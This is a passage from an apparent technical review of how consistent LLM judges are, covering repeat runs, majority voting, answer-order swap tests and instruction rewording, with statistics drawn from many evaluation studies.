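In a small additional test, Yagubyan tried a second prompt template with both judges on ten questions, running 20 trials per template. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The second template also told the judge to think step by step, so it was more than a paraphrase of the first. Chance could also explain some of the changes. On a question with a true split of 54 to 46, two sets of 20 trials with the same template would produce different majorities nearly half the time. The test did not repeat the trials with the same template to check for this.

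### What a majority vote can repair

The obvious remedy is to run each comparison several times and keep the most common verdict. If every item had a 13.6% chance of a minority verdict on each run, three votes would recover the majority with probability

0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 = 0.95.

Yagubyan found that three votes matched the 50-trial majority only about 90% of the time on average, and that reaching 95% took 11 votes. The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes every item is equally unstable. The next table shows how the number of votes needed varies by item, assuming independent runs and two possible verdicts.

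| Chance of the minority verdict on one run | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 13.6% | 86% | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 24% | 76% | 85% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 46% | 54% | 56% | 61% | 72% |

Yagubyan's questions followed this pattern. For the 14 with average flip rates below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and did not reach 95% even with 50. Giving every item 11 votes would be wasteful. A few votes on each item will identify most of the unstable ones, and the remaining votes can go to those.

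Some items will stay unsettled however many times the judge is asked. Four of GPT-4o-mini's questions had flip rates of 44% or 46%. A fair coin tossed 50 times lands on its less frequent side 44% of the time on average, so a judge with no preference would be expected to produce results like these. Calling such an item a tie is more accurate than reporting whichever answer got 27 votes out of 50 as the winner.

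Voting can't correct errors that recur on every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared language models with trained human raters of essays. Nine of the twelve judges reached the study's reliability threshold with one score per essay, and the other three needed two. But when the study compared the best judge with a second trained rater on four essay sets, the judge matched human scores more closely on only one. Each judge had its own tendency to be harsh or lenient, so repeating the scoring makes its estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

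Voting brings verdicts closer to human ones when errors are partly random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each to spot summaries that contradict their source. Using the majority verdict from each model's three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off random sampling lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The paper takes this as a sign that removing randomness hurts, but the drops are no larger than the usual differences between runs, so they may be due to chance.

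### Other judges, and temperature zero

Qwen3-32B was the most consistent judge Haldar and Hockenmaier tested on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. This means that any two runs disagreed at least 26% of the time on average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun altered 21.2% of outcomes while moving the average score by about a point. Norman and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

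*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports the largest test at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on standard question sets, always showing the answers in the same order, so shuffling can't explain the disagreements between runs. The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, averaged over items.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
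| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% |

With Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, 87.5% of comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. On the remaining 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. As in Yagubyan's study, instability was concentrated in a minority of items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports the explanation that the unstable items are near-ties. It tested Jev, a judge that returns a probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

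Ayyagari's comparison of the judges is less certain than the finding that the effect exists. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, which may have returned some stored replies instead of computing new ones. That would make a judge look more consistent than it is, and could explain part of Haiku's near-perfect record. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget it allows, which could have made it more or less consistent.

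The rankings changed much less than the verdicts. Any two of Gemini's ten Arena-Hard rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.96 on average, and its top three and top five systems were always the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less steady, with an average tau of 0.90 and a different top three in more than half of all pairs of runs. Even so, every judge kept the same system in first place. Ayyagari also estimated that, even with a perfectly repeatable judge, five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems in the Arena-Hard ranking would be too close to separate, because a different sample of questions could reverse them. Run-to-run variation added at most one more pair.

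*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, similarly found over ten runs with GPT-4o mini that noise between runs was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models. But it was about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking.

Raising the temperature does not necessarily change how responses rank by average score. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of five repeated scores rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the known levels of the responses stayed at about 0.88. However, the test responses came from widely separated levels, so they were easier to order than two good reports would be.

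### Repeat runs on long answers

Research teams have regraded long reports mainly to check that their benchmark averages are stable, and the averages generally are. *MiroEval* (2026) judged four research systems three times on 30 tasks. Overall scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the ranking was the same each time. In *DR Tulu* (2025), GPT-4.1 graded the same outputs a second time, and the averages on two long-form benchmarks changed by 0.16 and 0.25 points. *ViDR* (2026) also found stable scores when the same judge graded a sample of research reports three times.

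A single report's score varies much more than such averages do. *RubricAtlas* (2026) regraded 100 long reports with a DeepSeek model and estimated a standard deviation of 4.1 points per report, but only 0.42 points for an average over 98 tasks. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a report whose true score is 5 points higher than another's would still score lower in about 19% of single gradings. For two systems whose true averages over the whole benchmark differ by 1 point, the order would be reversed in fewer than 5% of gradings. The regrading also used shorter wording for some criteria, so the 4.1 points include a little variation caused by wording.

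Averaging repeated scores also makes the scoring of long technical answers more reliable. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each of 20 proposed solutions to a space-mission problem five times. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between the solutions, was 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the average of five. The standard formula for averaging k independent scores, kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), gives the same figure with r = 0.748 and k = 5.

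Requiring a submission to meet every criterion can make the overall result less stable than the individual verdicts. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if it meets every relevant criterion. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of changing on a rerun, a submission that had met all of 20 criteria would fail the rerun about 18% of the time.

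None of these long-report studies measures how often a judge reverses its choice between two particular reports when it sees them again in the same order. The pairwise studies used shorter material. Ayyagari capped answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and did not report results by length. Verdicts on longer reports might be less stable, because the judge has more points to weigh and its explanation can diverge in more places, or more stable, if the extra length exposes larger differences in quality. Until someone repeats pairwise comparisons of full reports, flip rates from short answers are only a rough guide to how often a judge would reverse its choice between the two bus reports.

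## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

Unlike repeat runs, which keep the prompt fixed, a swap test changes only the order of the two answers, so it measures the position offset in the model above.

### The swap test

In the bus example, a program first shows the judge the report that recommends phased replacement as A and the report that recommends buying the whole fleet as B. It then sends the same instruction with the two reports exchanged. The letters now stand for different reports, so the program translates each verdict back into a report before comparing them. If the judge may call ties, there are nine possible results:

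| Winner with the phased report first | Winner with the phased report second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Phased | Phased | Same winner |
| Whole fleet | Whole fleet | Same winner |
| Tie | Tie | Tie in both orders |
| Phased | Whole fleet | First answer favoured twice |
| Whole fleet | Phased | Second answer favoured twice |
| Phased | Tie | Tie in one order, first answer favoured in the other |
| Tie | Whole fleet | Tie in one order, first answer favoured in the other |
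| Whole fleet | Tie | Tie in one order, second answer favoured in the other |
| Tie | Phased | Tie in one order, second answer favoured in the other |

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) counts the last four results as position bias too, and takes the direction of the bias from the verdict that isn't a tie.

A careful swap test also repeats each order, to separate position bias from noise.

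### Changed verdicts and net lean

Swap tests produce two figures that are easy to confuse. The change rate is the share of pairs whose outcome changes with the order. The net lean is how far the share of verdicts won by the first answer departs from 50%. Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders and never call a tie:

| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 70 | 70 |
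| First answer favoured twice | 30 | 15 |
| Second answer favoured twice | 0 | 15 |
| Change rate | 30% | 30% |
| Verdicts won by the first answer, out of 200 | 130 (65%) | 100 (50%) |
| Net lean | 15 points | 0 |

Judge Q has no net lean, but on 30 of the 100 pairs its choice depends on which answer it reads first. Without ties, the net lean is half the difference between the share of pairs where the judge picks whichever answer comes first and the share where it picks whichever comes second. The net lean therefore can't exceed half the change rate.

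Real judges can behave like judge Q. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested three unnamed models with up to 12 calls per order. On one set of preference data, a model was fully consistent on 37% of pairs, favoured the first answer on 30% and favoured the second on 33%, so its net lean was close to zero. A single differing verdict in 24 calls made a pair count as inconsistent, so an ordinary two-call test would probably find fewer changes.

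The change rate, or how often swapping the answers changes the verdict, is more useful to someone choosing between two particular reports. The net lean toward one position matters more for a leaderboard, especially one that always shows the judge the same system's answer first.

### The first demonstrations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* how much the order of the answers alone could change a result. They had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers to 80 questions in both orders. The answers came from ChatGPT and two small open models, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B.

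| Judge | Opponent of Vicuna-13B | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's answer beat ChatGPT's on 2 of the 80 questions when it came first and on 66 when it came second. GPT-4 tended to favor the first answer instead. Both judges showed these preferences despite instructions not to let the order affect their judgment.

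Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only four questions when it compared Vicuna with the much weaker Alpaca, and Vicuna's win rate stayed the same. This fits the theory that verdicts change most easily when the two answers are close in quality.

### Fifteen judges and the effect of the quality gap

Shi and colleagues extended the test to 15 judges, 22 tasks and about 40 systems, with over 150,000 evaluations. The questions came from MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. The judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, in both orders.

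The team first ruled out chance as the main explanation. They ran a sample of prompts three times at temperature 1, and GPT-4's most common verdict made up 97% of its MT-Bench runs on average, so two runs disagreed roughly 6% of the time. Swapping the answers changed GPT-4's outcome on 18% of pairs, about three times that rate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also changed its verdict on 18% of pairs in MT-Bench. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 43% of pairs in MT-Bench and 77% in DevBench. The direction of the bias depended on the task as well as the judge. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second. A correction estimated on one kind of task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

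Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between the answers had the strongest influence on consistency, with wider gaps giving more consistent verdicts. However, part of this result follows from how they measure the gap. They define it as the distance of a system's win rate from 50%, and calculate the win rate from the same judge's verdicts, counting each inconsistent pair as half a win. A judge that was inconsistent on every pair would therefore give every system a win rate of 50% and a gap of zero, however different the answers were. A gap of 40 points requires at least 80% of pairs to be consistent. The contrast between Vicuna's two opponents in the 2023 experiment is cleaner evidence, because the opponent changes while the judge stays the same.

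Average answer length slightly helped to predict the direction of the bias, but the length of the question or of the whole prompt added almost nothing. Answers in collections like MT-Bench are short, so these results don't show what happens when a judge has to read 9,000 tokens of one report before reaching the other.

### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman and colleagues ran the largest of these studies in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. They ran all judges at temperature 0. In one part of the study, they compared verdicts with the benchmarks' labels. In another, they had 17 of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times in both orders. In a third, they measured net lean on MT-Bench for all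 21 judges, as well as the effect of answer length, which a later section covers.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Change rate, MT-Bench | Change rate, JudgeBench | Reported net lean, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.020 |
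| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B and MiniMax M2.7 changed their verdicts about equally often when the order was swapped, but their reported leans differ by a factor of almost ten. MiniMax's verdicts were less consistent across repeated runs, so chance probably explains some of its changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest lean, 0.002, but the team didn't test it for changed verdicts. It could have changed many verdicts in both directions, with the changes canceling out to give a lean near zero.

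Gemini 2.5 Flash was both consistent and biased, like Qwen 3 8B. They were the only two judges with test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a reported lean above 0.10.

The reported leans may be too large. The paper defines the lean as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by one position, so Qwen 3 8B's reported lean means it picks its favoured position 69% of the time, the figure given earlier. But when there are no ties, the lean can be at most half the change rate. Qwen 3 8B's change rate is 18.9%, which limits the share to about 59%. The reported leans of Qwen 3 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost identical to their change rates, as we would expect if nearly every change went the same way and the calculation left out the halving. In that case the true leans are half as large, and no judge's lean exceeds 0.10. The treatment of ties could also have distorted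 the figures.

Average change rates rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the right answers are hard to find. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more consistent. This is probably because the margin depends on the judge as well as on the answers. If a judge can't work out the solution, both answers seem plausible, and it chooses by their order instead of by which one is right.

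The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. The 21 kappas ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th place to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 finished in the top four on all three benchmarks. The team switched off or limited reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges might do better with their usual settings.

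Raw agreement on MT-Bench is 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, partly because the two measures treat ties differently. The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much ties contribute. If chance agreement is one third, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511 implies that it matched the humans on 0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 67.4% of all items, compared with 84.9% when human ties are left out. Leaving out the ties therefore accounts for 17.5 points of its gap, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 16.3. For GPT-4o-mini, which had the widest gap, the two parts are 21.2 and 20.1 points.

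If the judges rarely call ties, chance agreement is closer to 0.4, and ties explain about two fifths of the gap instead of half. If ties were treated the same way in both measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa would be 15 to 20 points below its raw agreement, instead of 34.

Other recent tests confirm that order still matters, particularly for small judges. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of 1,120 pairs changed 25% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's verdicts, 44% of Qwen3-4B's and 76% of Llama 3 8B's. *BayesJudge* (2026) used SummEval, a collection of machine-written news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inconsistent on 908 pairs. It favoured whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on only 142 pairs. It favoured the second position on 68, the first on 38 and neither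 on the rest. Haiku's reported lean on MT-Bench was only 0.041, which is another sign that a judge's bias varies between tasks.

### Lists of answers

Three answers can appear in six orders and four in 24, so researchers usually test only some of them. Shi and colleagues had four judges pick the best of three answers and rotated the list so that each answer appeared in each position once. GPT-4o chose the same answer in all three rotations 68% of the time, compared with 76% consistency on pairs. Consistency fell from 82% on pairs to 67% on three answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

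These drops don't by themselves show that longer lists make order effects worse, because three verdicts have to match instead of two and there are more answers to choose from. A judge that picked at random would be consistent on half of all pairs but on only one in nine lists of three.

Order effects can also be small. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges produced 15,000 rankings of five answers. Depending on its position, an answer was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without bias. As with pairs, these percentages measure the overall preference for each position, not how many individual rankings would change if the answers were reordered.

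*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the answers causes mistakes as well as inconsistency. The team asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to pick the most factually reliable of four answers to each of 300 questions. They combined the results from seven orders and compared them with seven runs of the original order.

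| Judge | One run | Seven runs, same order | Seven orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% |

Varying the order of the answers corrected a net ten questions for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while repeating the same order had almost no effect. The paper's headline accuracies of 91.3% and 89.7% are higher, but they combine three rounds of seven orders, or 21 calls per question. Even with 21 calls, the improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

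### Lists of scores and criteria

Scoring one answer at a time removes any effect of answer order, but the prompt may still contain lists. A rubric often describes what earns each score from 1 to 5, and it may list several criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order of the score descriptions and the order of the criteria with six open models.

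The experiment on score descriptions used ten orders, with every score appearing twice in each position. A judge that responded only to the descriptions would choose each position about 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and the last 17%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions almost equally often.

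When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list also changed its average score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The difference between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest difference was 0.8 points.

Such shifts can change which answer ranks first. The team ranked four answers to each question twice, once by their average score over the ten orders of the score descriptions and once by their average over ten runs with the standard order. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these differences may come from broken ties. At temperature 0, a fixed order gives an answer nearly the same whole-number score on every run, so two or more of the four answers will often tie for first. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had a very small lean,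 changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of questions.

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced the average position effect by only 1%. Adding two worked examples to mark the ends of the scale reduced it by a third. Averaging over different orders brought scores closer to those of human raters, mainly for strongly biased judges. Averaging three orders gave 70% of the improvement from averaging ten, whereas averaging ten runs of a single order gave 8%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

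### Judging both orders

Choosing the order at random for each comparison needs no extra model calls and prevents an overall bias toward the first or second answer from favoring one system across many questions. The verdict on any single pair still depends on the order drawn.

For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues had the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and counted any disagreement as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still uses this rule, recording a win only if GPT-5.1 picks the same answer both times. The rule makes sense when disagreements occur because the answers are nearly equal, but it can discard most of the data from a strongly biased judge. In the 2023 comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT, the rule would have produced ties on 66 of the 80 questions when ChatGPT was the judge.

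Some researchers drop inconsistent pairs, which exaggerates the difference between systems. Suppose system X wins 36 of 100 pairs in both orders, system Y wins 24, and the other 40 are inconsistent. Counting the 40 as ties gives X a win rate of 56%, while dropping them gives 36/60, or 60%. The 60 remaining pairs are also the easier ones.

Averaging scores over both orders keeps more information than the tie rule does. If the phased bus report scores 9 to 6 when it comes first and 7 to 8 when it comes second, the tie rule makes it a draw, but the phased report wins on average, 8 to 7. Averaging works well if coming first adds roughly the same bonus to either report, but less well if the bonus depends on the report.

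Wang and colleagues checked the averaged scores against the majority verdict of three human annotators on their 80 questions. Asking GPT-4 for its explanation before its scores by itself raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 56.5%.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Cost with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one run | 52.7% | 44.4% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, one run | 56.5% | 52.6% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, six runs in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% | $6.38 |
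| Explanation first, three runs in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% | $6.38 |

The last two rows use the same number of runs, so comparing them is the fair test of swapping. Swapping added 1.6 points for GPT-4 (about one question out of 80) and 3.1 points for ChatGPT (about two and a half questions). Most of the total improvement came from explaining first and from repetition.

Disagreement between runs also helped identify which questions humans should judge. Replacing GPT-4's verdict with the human majority on the 16 questions where its six verdicts were most divided raised accuracy from 62.5% to 73.8%. This means that GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of those 16 questions, compared with 21 of the other 64. The remaining errors show that swapping the order can't catch every mistake, since a judge can prefer the wrong answer just as firmly in both orders.

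### Adaptive repetition

Vardasbi and colleagues use fewer model calls by repeating only the comparisons that are tied. They ask the model once in each order, then repeat both orders until one answer has more votes or they reach 24 calls.

The method relies on at least one of the two orders giving the same verdict all 12 times, which happened for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Suppose the phased report always wins when it comes first. It then gets at least one of the two votes in every round. The count stays level as long as the other report also wins when it comes first, but a single win from second place puts the phased report two votes ahead. Later rounds can't reduce that lead, so stopping there gives the same winner as making all 24 calls.

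The procedure matched the accuracy of 24 calls while using an average of 4.6 overall, about 81% fewer, with individual averages ranging from 3.1 to 9.4. A second version also asks the judge how confident it is and stops sooner on pairs that look deadlocked. It needed 2.4 to 4.7 calls and was slightly less accurate. For two reports of 9,000 tokens each, the judge would read about 430,000 tokens over 24 calls, or about 84,000 at the first version's average of 4.6. The team didn't test reports of that length, so the number of calls could be different.

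Both versions were more accurate than asking once in each order. Part of that advantage may come from the test data, in which every pair has a winner. If a tie counts as a miss, any method that breaks ties will gain accuracy, even when many of its choices are little better than guesses. The majority may also be narrow. For example, an answer wins by 13 votes to 11 if it wins all 12 calls in which it comes first and the other answer wins 11 of the 12 in which their places are swapped. Such a result is better reported as a near-tie than as a clear win. Pairs that are still level after 24 calls remain ties, and they use the most calls of any pairs in the test.

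## Experiments that reword the judge's instructions

Researchers can also keep both answers and their order fixed and change the instruction. Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often lump together three kinds of change, which might look like this in the bus example:

| Change | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Decide which report better serves the person who asked" becomes "Choose the report that is more useful to the person who asked" | No |
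| Output format | The judge answers A, B or tie without giving reasons | No |
| Criteria | Accuracy decides, and coverage and clarity count only if both reports are equally accurate | Sometimes |

A judge might prefer the better-sourced report under the original instruction and the report that covers the power grid under the accuracy-first instruction. Both verdicts could be correct. If a paraphrase causes the same switch, the wording has influenced the result. Changing the format doesn't change which report is better, but a judge that gives no reasons has less text of its own to draw on for its verdict.

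Measuring any of these effects requires rerunning the judge with the same instructions. If a new instruction changes 23 outcomes in 100 and a plain rerun changes 19, the instruction accounts for only about four. Both instructions need a rerun, because one may be noisier than the other. Yagubyan's small test, in which a second template changed a quarter of the majority verdicts, lacked this check. Reruns alone aren't enough. In a pilot by Zhu, a judge gave 20 responses exactly the same scores in two runs, but it might have scored them differently under another phrasing.

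### Paraphrases in JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the most careful test of rewording the instructions without changing their meaning. The September 2026 version of their benchmark, JudgeSense, has 880 items from collections that people had already labelled: 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 news summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a medical query, and 130 pairs of MT-Bench answers to compare for quality.

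Each item comes with two wordings of the same instruction. One factuality instruction is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Its paraphrase is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The team sent each item to the judge four times, twice with each wording, and calculated the loss of agreement as described in the theory section. Pairs of answers appeared in both orders, so a judge that always answered A would be right only half the time.

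The 25 judges came from eight companies, and all but one ran at temperature 0. The table leaves out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time or returned too few usable answers.

| Task | Possible answers | Judges included | Agreement lost through rewording | Clearly above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
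| Preference | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points | Not established |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points | Not established |

The last column depends on how the team counted the judges. Seven of the 25 came from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. All four tasks cleared the two-point threshold when the team treated every judge as independent, but only coherence and factuality did when it grouped judges by maker. Preference came close, with a p-value of 0.042, or 0.083 after correction for testing four tasks. The team chose the threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of five points, only coherence would have passed.

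Most judges repeated nearly all their verdicts, so the loss is close to the share of items on which rewording changed the verdict. On preference, the task most like comparing two reports, rewording changed the verdict on about one item in 22 on average. Judges differed widely on this task. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4 points and Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. On relevance, the 8-billion, 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 lost 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points.

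The team also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. On coherence, the model's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. As theory predicts, the extra noise hid part of the effect of rewording, so a sensitivity figure measured in one software setup may not apply in another.

It is less certain that every pair is a pure paraphrase. No human or model independently rated whether the 40 pairs of instructions call for the same judgement. Some also differ slightly in format. For example, one relevance instruction ends with "Answer A or B only" and another with "Reply with A or B". The benchmark counts an unusable reply as a disagreement. On relevance, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unusable in one set of calls and 12% in the other, so the apparent effect of wording there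 was largely due to replies that didn't follow the format. The table excludes that result because the judge's self-agreement was too low. The study included no OpenAI models.

### Five-point scales and the withdrawn version

Agreement fell about three times as much for coherence as for factuality, but much of the difference comes from the scale. A judge choosing among five scores can disagree with itself in more ways than one choosing between yes and no. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the coherence scores to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. This was still the largest of the four losses, about 1.3 times the loss for factuality. A different cutoff would have reduced the loss by a different amount.

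Most of the changes were by a single point, as indicated by a median quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.82 between the two wordings. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. A one-point change can still decide which of two reports scores higher. The judges were also inaccurate on this task. The best one matched the experts' rounded average on 45% of summaries, while answering "4" every time would have matched it on 35%.

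These results don't show that pairwise comparison is less sensitive to rewording than scoring, because the tasks used different items. A pairwise verdict can also hide an effect of rewording, since it stays the same when a strong preference for one answer becomes a weak one.

The September 2026 version replaces one that the team withdrew after review. The earlier paper described its items as drawn from benchmarks, but the team had written them directly into the program. The better answer came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered A looked perfectly consistent and perfectly accurate. One factuality instruction also reversed the meaning of yes and no, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly counted as contradicting itself.

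The team also withdrew a conclusion that the task matters more than the choice of judge. That conclusion was based on three models from one company, and in the new data task and judge matter about equally. The results also contradicted another claim, that the newest models are the least consistent. The newest Gemini model was the most consistent of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks.

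### Five wordings compared with human raters

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They tested five models on 12 datasets with an original instruction and four rewordings, at a temperature close to zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of ratings. Kappa was 0.89 across five identical runs. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table but is given as 0.24 in the text, so the exact size of the drop is unclear.

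Ten human raters given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so by this measure the models depended on wording far more than people did. The effect varied by task, with an average kappa of 0.69 for judging whether an answer follows from the supplied evidence and 0.28 for scoring open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

Some of the rewordings, however, slightly changed the meaning. For example, an instruction to judge whether a response is "understandable" became one to judge whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", but a dense reply can be understandable without being easy. When human annotators rated whether pairs of instructions required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. Part of the lost agreement may therefore come from slight differences in what the judges were told to assess. Those differences and the longer scales could explain why the effect looks so much larger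 than in JudgeSense.

### Eight instruction packages on Arena-Hard

Louise Yorke tested changes to format and criteria in October 2026 for *Behind Aggregate Scores*. GPT-4.1 compared answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke chose two models that were nearly even in their published comparison, so the set contains many near-ties.

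The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five verdicts, from a significant win for one answer to a significant win for the other. Yorke coded these from −2 to 2 and averaged the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, zero as a tie and a negative average as a loss. A slight preference in one order was therefore enough for a win or a loss if the other order was a tie. The overall score rescales the averages to run from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two systems are level.

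Yorke tested eight instruction packages, covering every combination of three choices: whether the judge used Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before the verdict or returned only the label, and whether it received a sentence describing the prompt as a coding task. Yorke ran the default package three times and every other package twice, all at temperature 0 and on the same day.

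| Package | Change in score | Outcomes changed on its own rerun | Outcomes changed from default | Extra change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | 21.2% | – | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
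| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 points |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

The last column shows what remains after subtracting the average rerun disagreement of the two packages. For the label-only package, this is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points.

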